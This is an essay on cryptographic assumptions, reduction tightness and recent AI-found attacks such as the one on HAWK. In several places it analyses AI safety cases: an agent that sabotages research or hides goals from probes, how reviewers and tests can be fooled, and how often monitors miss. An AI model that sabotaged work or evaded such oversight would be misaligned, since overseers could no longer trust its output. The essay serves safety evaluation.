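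Oded Goldreich's *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, written for a 2013 workshop, describes the field as a directed graph whose arrows are implications between assumptions and the tools built from them. Goldreich wants cryptographers to announce "We have primitive P, assuming A" instead of "We have primitive P".

### When the assumption restates the conclusion

Logical weakness cannot be the only test, because the weakest assumption that supports any conclusion is always the conclusion itself. If A implies that a scheme is secure, then "the scheme is secure" is at least as weak as A. A cryptographer who cared only about weakness would therefore have no objection to Alice's signatures.

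The governing principle of *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) is that assumptions should be independent of the schemes they support. Goldwasser and Kalai had seen a sharp increase in new assumptions that were complex to define and hard to separate from the schemes built on them. They warned that if this continued, the field could end up assuming that the scheme itself was secure.

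Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two long-standing critics of security proofs, argue in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that researchers have little incentive to solve an obscure problem that appears in a single proof. The solution might not break the scheme, and the scheme's designers could quickly publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem. Few people therefore try, and the assumption goes untested.

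Independence isn't essential, though. Naor points out that the security of common block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, can't be based on any assumption simpler than "this cipher is secure". People trust AES anyway because so much depends on it and so many researchers have tried to break it.

### Assumptions that somebody could refute

Naor proposes asking how someone could show that an assumption is false. Ideally, a designer could publish a puzzle that people can solve if and only if the assumption is false. Anyone could then try the puzzle without the designer's help.

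Publishing one random N is not quite enough to test a factoring assumption. Suppose the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can factor more than one in a million of these numbers, but two in a million are easy to factor. The assumption is false, yet the published N is almost certainly a hard one. The designer could list millions of numbers and ask for the factors of any one of them, but Naor gives a much shorter puzzle. The designer publishes a hash function h and a target string c, and asks for two primes p and q of the right size such that h(pq) = c. A great many products hash to c, so a solver who can factor the easy ones can try numbers that hash to c until one of them is easy. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying and hashing.

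Naor sorts assumptions by how much work the designer has to do. Let ε be the success rate that no attacker can exceed if the assumption holds.

- An assumption is **efficiently falsifiable** if the work of making the puzzle and checking the answer grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Factoring is in this class. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, the logarithm is 40, while 1/ε itself is about a trillion.
- An assumption is **falsifiable** if the work may grow with 1/ε. RSA is in this class. The designer seems to need a long list of numbers, because an e-th root, unlike a pair of primes, does not show that N was the right kind of number.
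- An assumption is **somewhat falsifiable** if the designer may have to run the attacker's program. Difference RSA is in this class, because the attacker chooses its questions as it goes and no fixed puzzle can answer them all.

The assumption that G is a pseudorandom generator is falsifiable if the designer may keep an answer key. The designer publishes a long list of pairs, each containing one output of G and one random string in random order. A solver falsifies the assumption by telling them apart noticeably more often than chance. Most definitions of secure encryption, including those that cover chosen-ciphertext attacks, are only somewhat falsifiable. A good reduction can therefore replace a claim that is awkward to test with one that outsiders can test by solving a published puzzle.

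Some assumptions are in none of these classes. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, for example, concerns algorithms that receive two numbers, g and h, and output a pair gᶻ and hᶻ with the same exponent z. The assumption is that for every such algorithm there is another that produces the same pairs and also outputs z, so the first algorithm must in some sense "know" z. Refuting this would require exhibiting an algorithm and showing that no such companion algorithm exists. Claims about AI can have the same form, such as the claim that for every model with a hidden goal, some probe of the model's internals would reveal the goal. Building a model that defeated every known probe would not refute this claim, because an unknown probe might still work.

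### Goals that falsifiable assumptions may not reach

Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, showed that the usual kind of proof cannot establish the security of succinct non-interactive arguments, an important goal in cryptography, from any falsifiable assumption.

Gentry and Wichs call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can decide whether the adversary won. Nearly all common cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable. A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, is a single short message that convinces a checker that a problem has a solution, although the solution may be very long. Gentry and Wichs proved that no black-box reduction, meaning one that uses the attacker only by running it, can establish the security of a SNARG from any falsifiable assumption.

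In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Imagine an attacker with unlimited computing power that outputs false statements with short messages that the checker accepts.
2. Because the messages are so short, it is possible to design this attacker so that no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from true statements with honest messages. An efficient program can produce the honest ones.
3. A black-box reduction has to work with every successful attacker, so with this one's help it wins the assumption's game.
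4. Now replace the attacker with the efficient program. The reduction and the referee are both efficient, so neither behaves noticeably differently, and the reduction still wins.
5. Everything in the game is now efficient, so the assumption was false all along.

The fourth step needs an efficient referee, because a referee with unlimited time could notice the swap. The result therefore does not cover assumptions like knowledge of exponent. The theorem assumes that sufficiently hard problems exist, and it covers attackers that may choose their false statement after seeing the system's public setup. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) partly extended the barrier to attackers that must choose it before seeing the setup.

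Some designers have responded by changing the goal. If the two sides may exchange several messages, a fairly mild assumption about hash functions is enough. Others have accepted stronger or stranger assumptions. In *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a SNARG that is secure against attackers that choose their false statement beforehand. It relies on two standard assumptions, a widely believed conjecture about randomness in computation, and a new assumption about logic. The new assumption is roughly that a certain weak system of arithmetic cannot prove the correctness of any quick method for certifying that some logical truths have only long proofs. The researchers defend it by arguing that refuting it would give a surprisingly simple answer to a challenge that the logician Alexander Razborov posed in 2015. They rejected a simpler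 version because it contradicts another conjecture that logicians already believe.

No theorem like this exists for AI safety, but a company faces a similar choice. The claim that a research agent M never sabotages its work is not falsifiable in Gentry and Wichs's sense, because the referee cannot efficiently decide whether M has sabotaged it. The company can either narrow the claim to something the referee can decide efficiently or rely on an assumption that nobody can test.

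### The random oracle

Many practical schemes have proofs that treat a hash function as a random oracle. In these proofs, the attacker cannot compute hashes itself. It has to send each input to the referee, who returns a fresh random string for a new input and the same string as before for a repeated one.

The statement "this hash function is a random oracle" is known to be false, so it is not an assumption in the sense of the previous examples. A real hash function is a short public program that anyone can run to compute its output on any input. Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi designed schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function in its place.

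Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Goldreich regards such a proof as a sanity check for theoretical purposes. He considers a design that fails in the ideal world certainly bad, but would say only that one that succeeds is "not insecure" in that world. He accepts that a practical designer may have nothing better. Koblitz and Menezes are less worried, writing that after more than two decades the only failures are contrived schemes that break obvious rules of good design. They also cite Daniel Bernstein's suggestion to treat the oracle as a stipulation that the attack will not exploit any features of the hash function. This is more useful than a false statement about the hash function because an assessor can see from it which attacks the proof leaves out.

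Koblitz and Menezes also give an example where avoiding the random oracle made a scheme worse. Rosario Gennaro, Halevi and Tal Rabin designed a variant of RSA signatures whose proof doesn't need one. In their scheme, an attacker who has Bob's signature on a message can easily make a new public key that makes the signature appear to be the attacker's own. If the message were a lottery number, the attacker could claim Bob's prize. The usual definition of a secure signature doesn't cover this attack, and ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist it.

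### Why failed attacks count as evidence

Nobody can prove that factoring is hard, so most of the evidence is that people have tried to factor large numbers and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed if a fast method existed.

For example, suppose somebody initially gives an assumption a 50% chance of being false. If the research so far would have exposed a false assumption 90% of the time, finding no flaw lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the research would have exposed it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. An assumption that nobody has examined in twenty years is like the second case, which is another reason to prefer simple assumptions that many systems share. Naor acknowledges that his classes don't account for an assumption's history, but a public puzzle lets people build that history.

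The calculation also depends on successful attacks becoming public. In December 2026, American agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the discovery was "new" and "valid" but would not name the algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that they would not publish the methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it makes the absence of published attacks less reassuring. *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) had already observed that a party that breaks one assumption can reduce trust in any other.

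AI can also strengthen the record of failed attacks that supports an assumption. Anthropic used a model to study lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The model found a new attack on some problems about structured lattices, but no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) counts the failure to find a better attack, along with new theoretical support, as "meaningful evidence" for the unstructured systems. The group asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, a reader can't tell a thorough search from a brief one. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its standards for encryption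 that resists quantum computers, but urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve. Decades of failed attacks by human researchers are weaker evidence about what such tools will find.

### Assumptions about training, models and people

The assumptions so far are mostly mathematical. "Factoring is hard" is a claim about every algorithm and a precisely defined set of numbers. A change of staff at a company can't make it false, and anyone can generate as many test cases as they like.

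AI safety cases mostly rely on empirical assumptions about training, what a finished model can do, or the people who check its work. An exploration guarantee, for example, is an assumption about training. It is evidence that a model is not passing up high reward by leaving strategies untried. Mathematical assumptions are rarer in this field. One is the no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns when a striking property of a circuit must have a short explanation.

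Empirical assumptions differ from mathematical ones in important ways. They can be true of one model and false of its successor. The developer often controls the only source of test cases. And a model or a reviewer, unlike a number, might behave differently when tested.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because cryptography makes empirical assumptions too. Goldreich notes that anyone who deploys a scheme must choose a key size, and so must assume something about the cost of computing at a particular time. Naor observed that people often call the human user the weakest link in a system's security, and he proposed making falsifiable assumptions about what users can do and proving security from them. A safety case based on human oversight would need something similar.

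### A checklist, and two familiar premises

The standards above suggest five questions to ask of a premise in a safety case:

1. Is it precise enough that two people would agree on what would make it false?
2. If it is false, could somebody demonstrate that in a way others can check?
3. Is it simpler than the conclusion it supports?
4. Do other systems rely on it too?
5. Can outsiders attack it, and would everyone hear if they succeeded?

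The premise "the tests resemble deployment" fails the first question, since any two things resemble each other in some way. The definition of a distinguisher can make it precise. Suppose M fails on a fraction p of test inputs and a fraction q of real ones, and a program can recognize failures. Then a distinguisher can run M on an input and output 1 if M fails. Its advantage at telling real inputs from test inputs is the difference between q and p. So if no distinguisher has an advantage above δ, q is at most p + δ. This is a small reduction, and the premise it needs isn't about harm.

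The premise could reasonably cover any distinguisher that someone can build from M, or from a model of similar ability, with a stated amount of training. If it covered every program, it would probably be false, because real tasks contain dates, typos and half-finished files that test writers leave out. If it covered only the distinguisher in the reduction, it would merely restate that M fails about equally often on test tasks and real tasks.

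A tester can check this version by mixing equal numbers of real and test inputs and inviting people to sort them, as in the puzzle for pseudorandom generators. If a model labels 60% correctly, its advantage is 0.2, and the premise no longer rules out a failure rate in deployment that is 20 percentage points higher than in testing. Small values of δ are much harder to support. To show that δ is below one in 10,000, a developer would have to show that accuracy stays below 50.005%. Even with a hundred million inputs, the random error in the measured accuracy would be as large as that 0.005-percentage-point difference from chance.

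The premise does less well on the last two questions. Each company has its own tests and users, and real inputs are usually private. An outside evaluator with access to the tests and the real inputs could run the contest, and several companies could share a method for building tests from past traffic. Even then, the contest covers only past use, and people may use a system differently next month.

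The other premise is that **reviewers notice serious errors**. A precise version might be that two reviewers with the code, the data and four hours have at least a 95% chance of finding an error that reverses an experiment's main result, whoever planted it. The premise has to cover sabotage because reviewers who catch 95% of accidental errors may catch far fewer of those chosen by a clever adversary. It sets a rate for the pair because the pair's rate depends on how the reviewers' mistakes overlap. If each misses 10% of errors, the pair misses 1% only if their mistakes are independent, and could miss the full 10% if they share a blind spot.

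Anyone can try to refute this premise by planting errors, and since the planter knows where they are, nobody has to judge afterwards whether the reviewers were right. If reviewers miss ten out of fifty, the premise is almost certainly false, because a pair that catches 95% would miss that many less than one time in a thousand. In Naor's terms the premise is at best somewhat falsifiable, since the test needs the actual reviewers. Fifty attempts would take 400 hours of their time, whereas a computer can check a factorization almost instantly. The company would also have to hide the planted errors among ordinary work, or the reviewers might be more careful than usual.

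Companies with similar reviewers could pool their results and have outside red teams or other AI models plant the errors. The premise is also simpler than the claim that M does not sabotage research, since it concerns one kind of error and doesn't mention M. Because it is so narrow, it doesn't cover an agent that withholds its best idea, which leaves no planted error for reviewers to find. The safety case would need another premise for that.

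## Tight and loose reductions

Even a simple, well-tested assumption supports only a weak guarantee if the reduction is inefficient. The reduction for Alice's encryption scheme was about as good as a reduction can be, because it turned an adversary with advantage ε into a distinguisher with the same advantage and nearly the same speed. Many other reductions produce a solver that is far slower than the attack or succeeds far less often. The system may then be much easier to break than the underlying problem is to solve.

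### Counting the loss

The definition of security for Alice's scheme is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as keys grow without limit and implies nothing about any particular key. A reduction may therefore lose any polynomial factor. It could run n¹⁰ times as long as the attack, where n is the key length, and still turn every efficient attack into an efficient solver. For a 1,024-bit key, the reduction would run 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the attack.

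Koblitz and Menezes give an example of the trouble this can cause. One well-known pseudorandom generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N and outputs a few bits after each squaring. An asymptotic theorem shows that the number of bits can safely grow in proportion to log log N, and some people took this to mean 9 bits per squaring for a 768-bit N. When Koblitz and Menezes put these figures into a concrete version of the theorem, it guaranteed security only against adversaries with negative running time.

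Concrete security avoids this by keeping the numbers in the theorem. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, call a system (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability greater than ε. A reduction turns an attack with time t and success probability ε into a solver with time t′ and success probability ε′. The ratio t/ε is roughly the work per success. For example, an attack that takes an hour and works one time in a thousand costs about a thousand hours per success. The tightness gap compares the solver's ratio with the attack's:

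(t′/ε′) ÷ (t/ε) = t′ε / tε′.

A reduction is tight if the solver it builds from an attack needs only a small factor more steps than the attack itself. If that factor is 2⁴⁰ and the best solver needs 2¹²⁸ steps, the theorem guarantees only that an attack needs at least 2⁸⁸ steps.

Using one assumption many times is a common source of loss. Suppose Alice sends q messages, each with a fresh seed, and no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above ε against her generator. The usual proof replaces the generator's outputs with truly random strings, one message at a time. Each replacement may add ε to the adversary's advantage, so the bound for the whole conversation is qε. Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) built a tool in Lean that checks such proofs and calculates the bound, including the factor for the number of uses. It doesn't check how long the reductions take to run, so a person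 still has to do that.

### Three proofs for RSA signatures

Full-domain-hash signatures show how much the loss can depend on the proof. To sign a message M, Bob hashes it to a number modulo N and publishes that number's e-th root, which he can compute because he knows the prime factors of N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with the hash of M. In the security game, a forger gets Bob's signatures on s messages of its choice and computes h hashes. It wins by producing a valid signature on a message that Bob hasn't signed.

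The proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle, so the reduction answers the forger's hash queries itself. It is given a random number y and has to use the forger to find the e-th root of y. It also has to sign messages for the forger without Bob's secret. For a message it may have to sign, it can pick a random number r and give rᵉ as the hash, which makes r a valid signature. But a forgery on that message would only reveal r, which the reduction already has. To find the root of y, it has to use y to compute the hash of the message that the forger eventually forges.

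In the first proof, the reduction gives y as the answer to one randomly chosen hash query, and it succeeds only if the forger forges a signature on the message in that query. Its chance of success is therefore the forger's divided by about h + s. Bellare and Rogaway suggest allowing for h = 2⁶⁰ hashes and s = 2³⁰ signatures, which makes the loss about 2⁶⁰. Even if nobody could compute an e-th root with probability above 2⁻⁶¹, the theorem would still allow a forger to succeed half the time.

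In 2000, Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, cut the loss without changing the scheme. His reduction works y into many hashes:

1. For each hash query, pick a fresh random r. With probability p, answer rᵉ, and otherwise answer y·rᵉ. Both look random to the forger.
2. If the forger asks for a signature on a message of the first kind, give it r. If it asks about a message of the second kind, give up.
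3. If the final forgery is on a message of the second kind, it equals r times the e-th root of y. Divide by r to get the root.

The reduction succeeds if all s signature requests are for the first kind of message and the forgery is for the second. The probability of this is pˢ(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1 − 1/(s + 1). Then pˢ is about 0.37 and 1 − p is about 1/s, so the loss is about 2.7s, regardless of how many hashes the forger computes.

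Bellare and Rogaway had already removed almost all of the loss by changing the scheme. In their probabilistic signature scheme, PSS, the signer mixes a new random string into the hash for every signature. This lets the reduction embed y in every hash that the forger computes. When the reduction must sign, it picks a new random string and sets that hash to rᵉ. This fails only if the forger has already tried the same string, which is extremely unlikely if the strings are long enough.

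Suppose the goal is to rule out any forgery that costs less than 2¹²⁸ steps per success. The three proofs need different assumptions about RSA:

| Scheme and proof | Approximate loss | RSA must resist attacks costing up to |
|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash, first proof | 2⁶⁰ | 2¹⁸⁸ |
| Full-domain hash, Coron's proof | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁵⁸ |
| PSS | almost none | 2¹²⁸ |

These figures leave out Coron's factor of 2.7, which adds between one and two to the exponent, and the time the reductions take to do one RSA calculation per query.

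The allowance of 2⁶⁰ hashes now looks small. Bitcoin miners computed about 2⁹³ hashes in 2023, according to *FO derandomization sometimes damages security* (Bernstein, 2024). Against a forger who could compute that many, the first proof would need RSA to resist attacks of up to 2²²¹ steps. The figure for Coron's proof would stay the same because it depends on the number of messages Bob signs. He can limit that to 2³⁰, but he can't limit how many hashes a forger computes.

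Cryptographers can compensate for a loose reduction by using longer keys. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash, with its first proof, needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee that PSS gives with 1,024 bits. Signing time grows roughly as the cube of the length, so signing would take about 38 times as long. By the same key-length formula, Coron's proof reduces the required length to a little over 2,000 bits. However, Micali and Reyzin (2002) point out in *Improving the Exact Security of Digital Signature Schemes* that some schemes with loose proofs are so efficient that, even with longer keys, they offer more proven security with less computation than schemes with tight proofs.

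### Artefact or weakness

Coron's proof removed a factor of about 2³⁰ from the original loss without changing full-domain hash, so that factor was an artefact of the first proof. Two years later, he argued that nobody could remove the remaining factor of s. In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, Kakvi and Kiltz showed that his argument is flawed because it covers only "certified" functions, for which anyone can check from the public key that no two inputs have the same output. They also gave a tight proof for RSA signatures from a stronger assumption.

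Designers who prefer tight proofs can also end up with a worse system. In elliptic-curve encryption, a secret key is a number a and the public key is a point aG, for a fixed point G. If all users share one curve, there is a tight proof that breaking at least one user's key is as hard as breaking a particular user's key. The reduction adds known random offsets to the target key aG to make keys for all the other users, then subtracts the right offset from whichever secret the attacker finds. If each user has a different curve, this method doesn't work and nobody knows a tight proof. Koblitz and Menezes point out that it would defy common sense to conclude that sharing a curve is safer.

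They describe four things that a large gap can mean. There may be a better proof that nobody has found, or a tight proof from a stronger assumption. Full-domain hash turned out to have both. There may be no tight proof but a convincing informal reason to think the gap is harmless. Or an attacker may be able to exploit the gap. They call this the "nightmare scenario", and it has happened several times.

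### Attacks on many targets

One kind of real loss comes from the number of targets. A message authentication code is a short tag that Alice computes from a message and a secret key, so that Bob, who has the same key, can tell whether anyone has altered the message. Suppose n pairs of users each have their own 128-bit key, and an attacker obtains every pair's tag for the same message. The attacker tries random keys and compares each resulting tag with the whole list. Each try has n chances to match, so the attacker can expect to find one of the keys after about 2¹²⁸/n tries, or about 2¹⁰⁸ for a million pairs.

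The natural reduction from one user to many has to guess which user the attacker will break, so it loses a factor of n, the number of users. Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar showed that attackers can exploit this whole factor. They found similar attacks on several published encryption schemes whose proofs covered only a single user, including one for encrypting disks.

The same thing happened to FrodoKEM, a system for sending secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. In its smallest version, FrodoKEM-640, Alice picks a random 128-bit message and encrypts it with Bob's public key, and they derive their shared key from the message. Encryption also needs random numbers, which Alice computes by hashing the message. This guards against chosen-ciphertext attacks because Bob can repeat the encryption after decrypting and reject any ciphertext that doesn't match.

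With this protection, each message has only one possible ciphertext under Bob's key, so an attacker can guess a message, encrypt it and see whether the guess was right. If cryptographers assume only that an attacker can't recover a message when Alice uses fresh random numbers, the best theorems for efficient schemes of this kind lose a factor of about 2q, where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes. Bernstein constructed encryption schemes for which hashing the message provably makes attacks almost q times as likely to succeed, so no proof from this assumption alone can remove the loss for every scheme. A tight proof exists under the stronger assumption that the attacker can't even tell which of two messages Alice encrypted.

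*Multi-ciphertext security degradation for lattices* (Bernstein, 2022) describes an attack on FrodoKEM-640 that exploits both how easy guesses are to check and the large number of targets. The attacker collects 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts sent to one public key, makes 2⁸⁸ guesses, and compares each guess with all the ciphertexts. That makes 2¹²⁸ comparisons, each with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of a match, so the chance of at least one match is about 63%. Bitcoin miners compute more than 2⁸⁸ hashes in a year, although each guess takes more work than a Bitcoin hash. FrodoKEM's designers had written that its parameters "comfortably match their target security levels with a large margin".

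The attack didn't contradict the usual definition of security, which gives the adversary only one ciphertext to break, but it was serious enough that the designers renamed the original system "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and proposed a new version. Alice now hashes a random string, called a salt, along with the message and sends the salt with the ciphertext. Each guess has to include a salt, so it can match only ciphertexts that use the same one. *Tight Multi-challenge Security Reductions for Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Glabush, Hövelmanns and Stebila, 2025) proves that the repair works. By its bound, if all the salts are different, 2⁸⁸ guesses have at most about a 2⁻³⁹ chance of hitting any of the ciphertexts. The proof, which treats the hash function as a random oracle, is tight against ordinary attackers but not against those who can query the hash function with a quantum computer.

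Bernstein prefers larger parameters to patches, since a 192-bit message leaves a wide margin even with 2⁶⁴ targets and patches are easier to get wrong. Yet designers often don't allow for loose proofs, and Koblitz and Menezes find that standards bodies generally don't either. MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to NIST, had an asymptotic proof, and its designers based its parameters on the best attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in about 2⁹⁵ steps instead of the intended 2¹²⁸. Their attack was consistent with the proof. According to Bernstein, MQDSS would have withstood it if the designers had increased the parameters to cover the loss.

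### Proofs for much larger systems

Sometimes the loss is so large that the theorem implies nothing about the system people use. Many of the new encryption standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. The solver gets many linear equations in n unknowns, each with a small random error added to its right-hand side, and has to find the unknowns. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve random instances could use a quantum computer to solve every instance of the older problem of finding short vectors in an n-dimensional lattice. The result is appealing because it seems to rule out the possibility that the random instances used as keys are easy.

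Regev's theorem is asymptotic. *Another look at tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2017) calculates a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters. *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (Gärtner, 2023) calculates that for the theorem to guarantee 128-bit security, the system's size, n, would have to be about 35,800, or 29,900 in a variant that allows a more efficient reduction. Systems in use have an n of about 1,000.

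The difference has two causes. First, the reduction turns an attack with running time T and success probability ε into a lattice solver whose running time grows at least as fast as n¹⁰T/ε³. An attack on a system with 128-bit security might be very fast and succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, in which case 1/ε³ alone is 2³⁸⁴. Second, the solver finds only approximately shortest vectors. This is easier than finding the shortest ones, so n has to be large for the problem to be hard. Even when Gärtner ignored the reduction's running time, n had to be about 9,400. An earlier analysis arrived at sizes close to those in use, but it treated the approximate problem as equally hard as the exact one.

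Gärtner concludes that Regev's theorem can't serve as a lower bound on the security of current systems, not that those systems are insecure. Trust in them therefore has to come from failed attacks on learning with errors at the sizes people use. People still cite the theorem. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein responds to someone who mentioned a theorem of this kind in favor of ML-KEM, the American standard, whose largest n is 1,024. Bernstein is a party to that dispute, since he opposes using ML-KEM without an older system alongside it, but Gärtner's figures support him on this point.

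### A million decisions

Theorems about AI debate have losses too, but a much simpler loss affects almost any safety case for an AI system that works for a long time. The following calculation illustrates this loss with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose an AI agent makes N decisions, and each one causes serious harm with probability at most ε. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most Nε, because the probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If a company wants this chance to be at most 1% over a million decisions, it needs

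ε ≤ 0.01 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸.

To support this, the company could run n independent tests and find no failures. If the true failure rate were ε, all the tests would pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about exp(−nε). For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so nε must be about 3 and n about 3 × 10⁸. If a person needs one minute to judge each test, judging them all takes five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 4.7 × 10⁸.

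The tests also have to resemble real use. If the best distinguisher has an advantage of δ at telling test inputs from real ones, the bound grows by Nδ, so δ also has to be below 10⁻⁸. The number of inputs needed to measure δ grows as 1/δ², so a sorting contest precise enough to show this would take more than 10¹⁶ inputs. No company could do this, so a company would need some other reason to believe that its tests are realistic enough.

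The factor of N is nearly tight if the failures are independent. A million independent decisions with ε = 10⁻⁸ lead to at least one failure with probability 0.995%, so a better proof could barely improve the bound of 1%. The bound is too pessimistic if failures come in clusters, as when one misunderstanding might spoil a thousand decisions in the same project. With the same ε, the chance of any failure would then be only about 0.001%. But clustering can also weaken the evidence for ε. If the test failures also come in clusters of a thousand, 3 × 10⁸ tests provide only about as much evidence as 3 × 10⁵ independent ones.

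An attacker makes the problem worse. They can search for an input that makes one copy of the agent fail and then use it against every copy, much as a guess against FrodoKEM-640 counted against every ciphertext at once. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't limit how often such attacks succeed.

In a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, the company can promise that fewer than 1% of decisions will be bad, instead of promising that none will be. This claim is about an average, so the reduction doesn't lose a factor of N. About 300 independent tests without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence.

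### What could serve as a longer key?

A longer key compensates well for a loose proof because it adds little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker. With a well-designed cipher, one extra bit roughly doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A company that wants to compensate for a proof that is loose by a factor of a million needs something in its AI system that it can increase at a modest cost and that makes failures much rarer.

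It could limit the number of dangerous decisions, just as Bob can limit the number of messages he signs. If restrictions on the agent leave only 1,000 of the million decisions able to cause serious harm, ε can be as high as 10⁻⁵, and 3 × 10⁵ clean tests are enough. The benefit grows only in proportion to the restriction, though, and an agent that can't do anything dangerous may not be able to do much that is valuable.

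More training or a larger model might reduce the failure rate, but a more capable agent may also be better at hiding sabotage. Bob doesn't have this problem when he chooses a longer key, because a longer key doesn't make the attacker any cleverer.

Adding independent checks is the closest equivalent to lengthening a cryptographic key, because the cost grows steadily while the miss rate falls exponentially. If reviewers each miss 10% of harmful decisions and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three misses 0.1% and a panel of eight misses one in 10⁸. But if no reviewer can recognize one harmful decision in a thousand, the miss rate never falls below one in a thousand, and there is little point in hiring a fourth reviewer. Reaching 10⁻⁸ therefore requires the very strong assumption that the reviewers share no blind spot larger than that. To confirm it by planting errors, the company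 would need about 3 × 10⁸ of them, as many as the tests that the reviewers were supposed to replace.

Changing the design may help more than adding reviewers. The salt in the repaired FrodoKEM stops an attacker from using one guess against many ciphertexts. A company could similarly choose reviewers at random from people and AI models with different training, so that an input that fools one reviewer is less likely to fool the next. How much this helps depends on how different the reviewers are.

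Nobody can run an attack that takes 2¹²⁸ steps, so cryptographers attack smaller keys, work out how the number of steps grows with key size, and extrapolate to the sizes in use. A company could similarly plant errors, measure how often one, two and three reviewers all miss them, and extrapolate to eight. If the rates were about 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the extrapolated rate for eight reviewers would be one in 100 million, which would look low enough. But a shared blind spot covering one error in 100,000 would barely affect those three measurements, and it would leave the miss rate a thousand times higher than the company needs.

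## What happens when an assumption turns out to be false

Between July and November 2026, AI companies announced that their models had found attacks on three assumptions that cryptographers or complexity theorists had relied on. In each case, researchers had already written down what depended on the assumption, so others could quickly work out what was affected. A fourth assumption, about ideal lattices, had been losing support for years.

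### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. NIST advanced it and eight others to the third round of a competition after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. HAWK's public key describes an ordinary square grid in hundreds of dimensions, but in scrambled coordinates that hide the directions of its axes. The private key undoes the scrambling. A symmetry of the grid is a way of moving it so that every point lands on a grid point and all distances stay the same. Anyone can see a few of the grid's symmetries from HAWK's public design.

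HAWK's designers first assumed that an attacker who sees many short vectors in the lattice can't produce a new one. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that turns one short vector into another, so the designers rewrote the assumption to exclude vectors obtained this way. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that an attacker who knew a further symmetry could replace HAWK's key-recovery problem with a lattice problem of at most half the dimension, which would halve the number of security bits. They took this as support for the rewritten assumption, because if recovering keys is as hard as people think, nobody can find another symmetry.

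An attacker can read the same theorem as instructions. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a suitable symmetry and built an attack on it in about 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe the attack, which in outline goes like this:

1. From the public key, compute a second lattice of dimension n, whose shortest vectors include one that reveals the symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, n is 256.
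2. This second lattice is almost a square grid. An existing method for such lattices finds the vector by solving a series of problems in dimension n/2 + 1, which is 129 for the smallest version.
3. Use van Gent and Pulles's theorem to get from the symmetry to the private key.

The expected work needed to recover a HAWK-256 key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack takes less than four hours on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK-256 was only meant as a challenge for attackers, and the larger versions are still impractical to break. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security.

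*Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK instead, and Encryption Consulting says NIST now lists it as withdrawn. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, which cites the discussion on NIST's public forum, the designers thought any repair would make HAWK uncompetitive, since its main attraction was compact signatures.

Van Gent and Pulles had identified which discovery would weaken HAWK and roughly by how much. Their theorem left open how hard the symmetry was to find, and the main evidence about that was two years of expert review. NIST had already warned in May about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", in a statement that a participant quoted in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). The attack is specific to HAWK, so it doesn't affect the other candidates in the competition or lattice cryptography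 in general.

### Ideal lattices

When an assumption fails, a system can lose its proof without being broken. This happened to ring-LWE, a more efficient version of learning with errors (LWE), which is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors.

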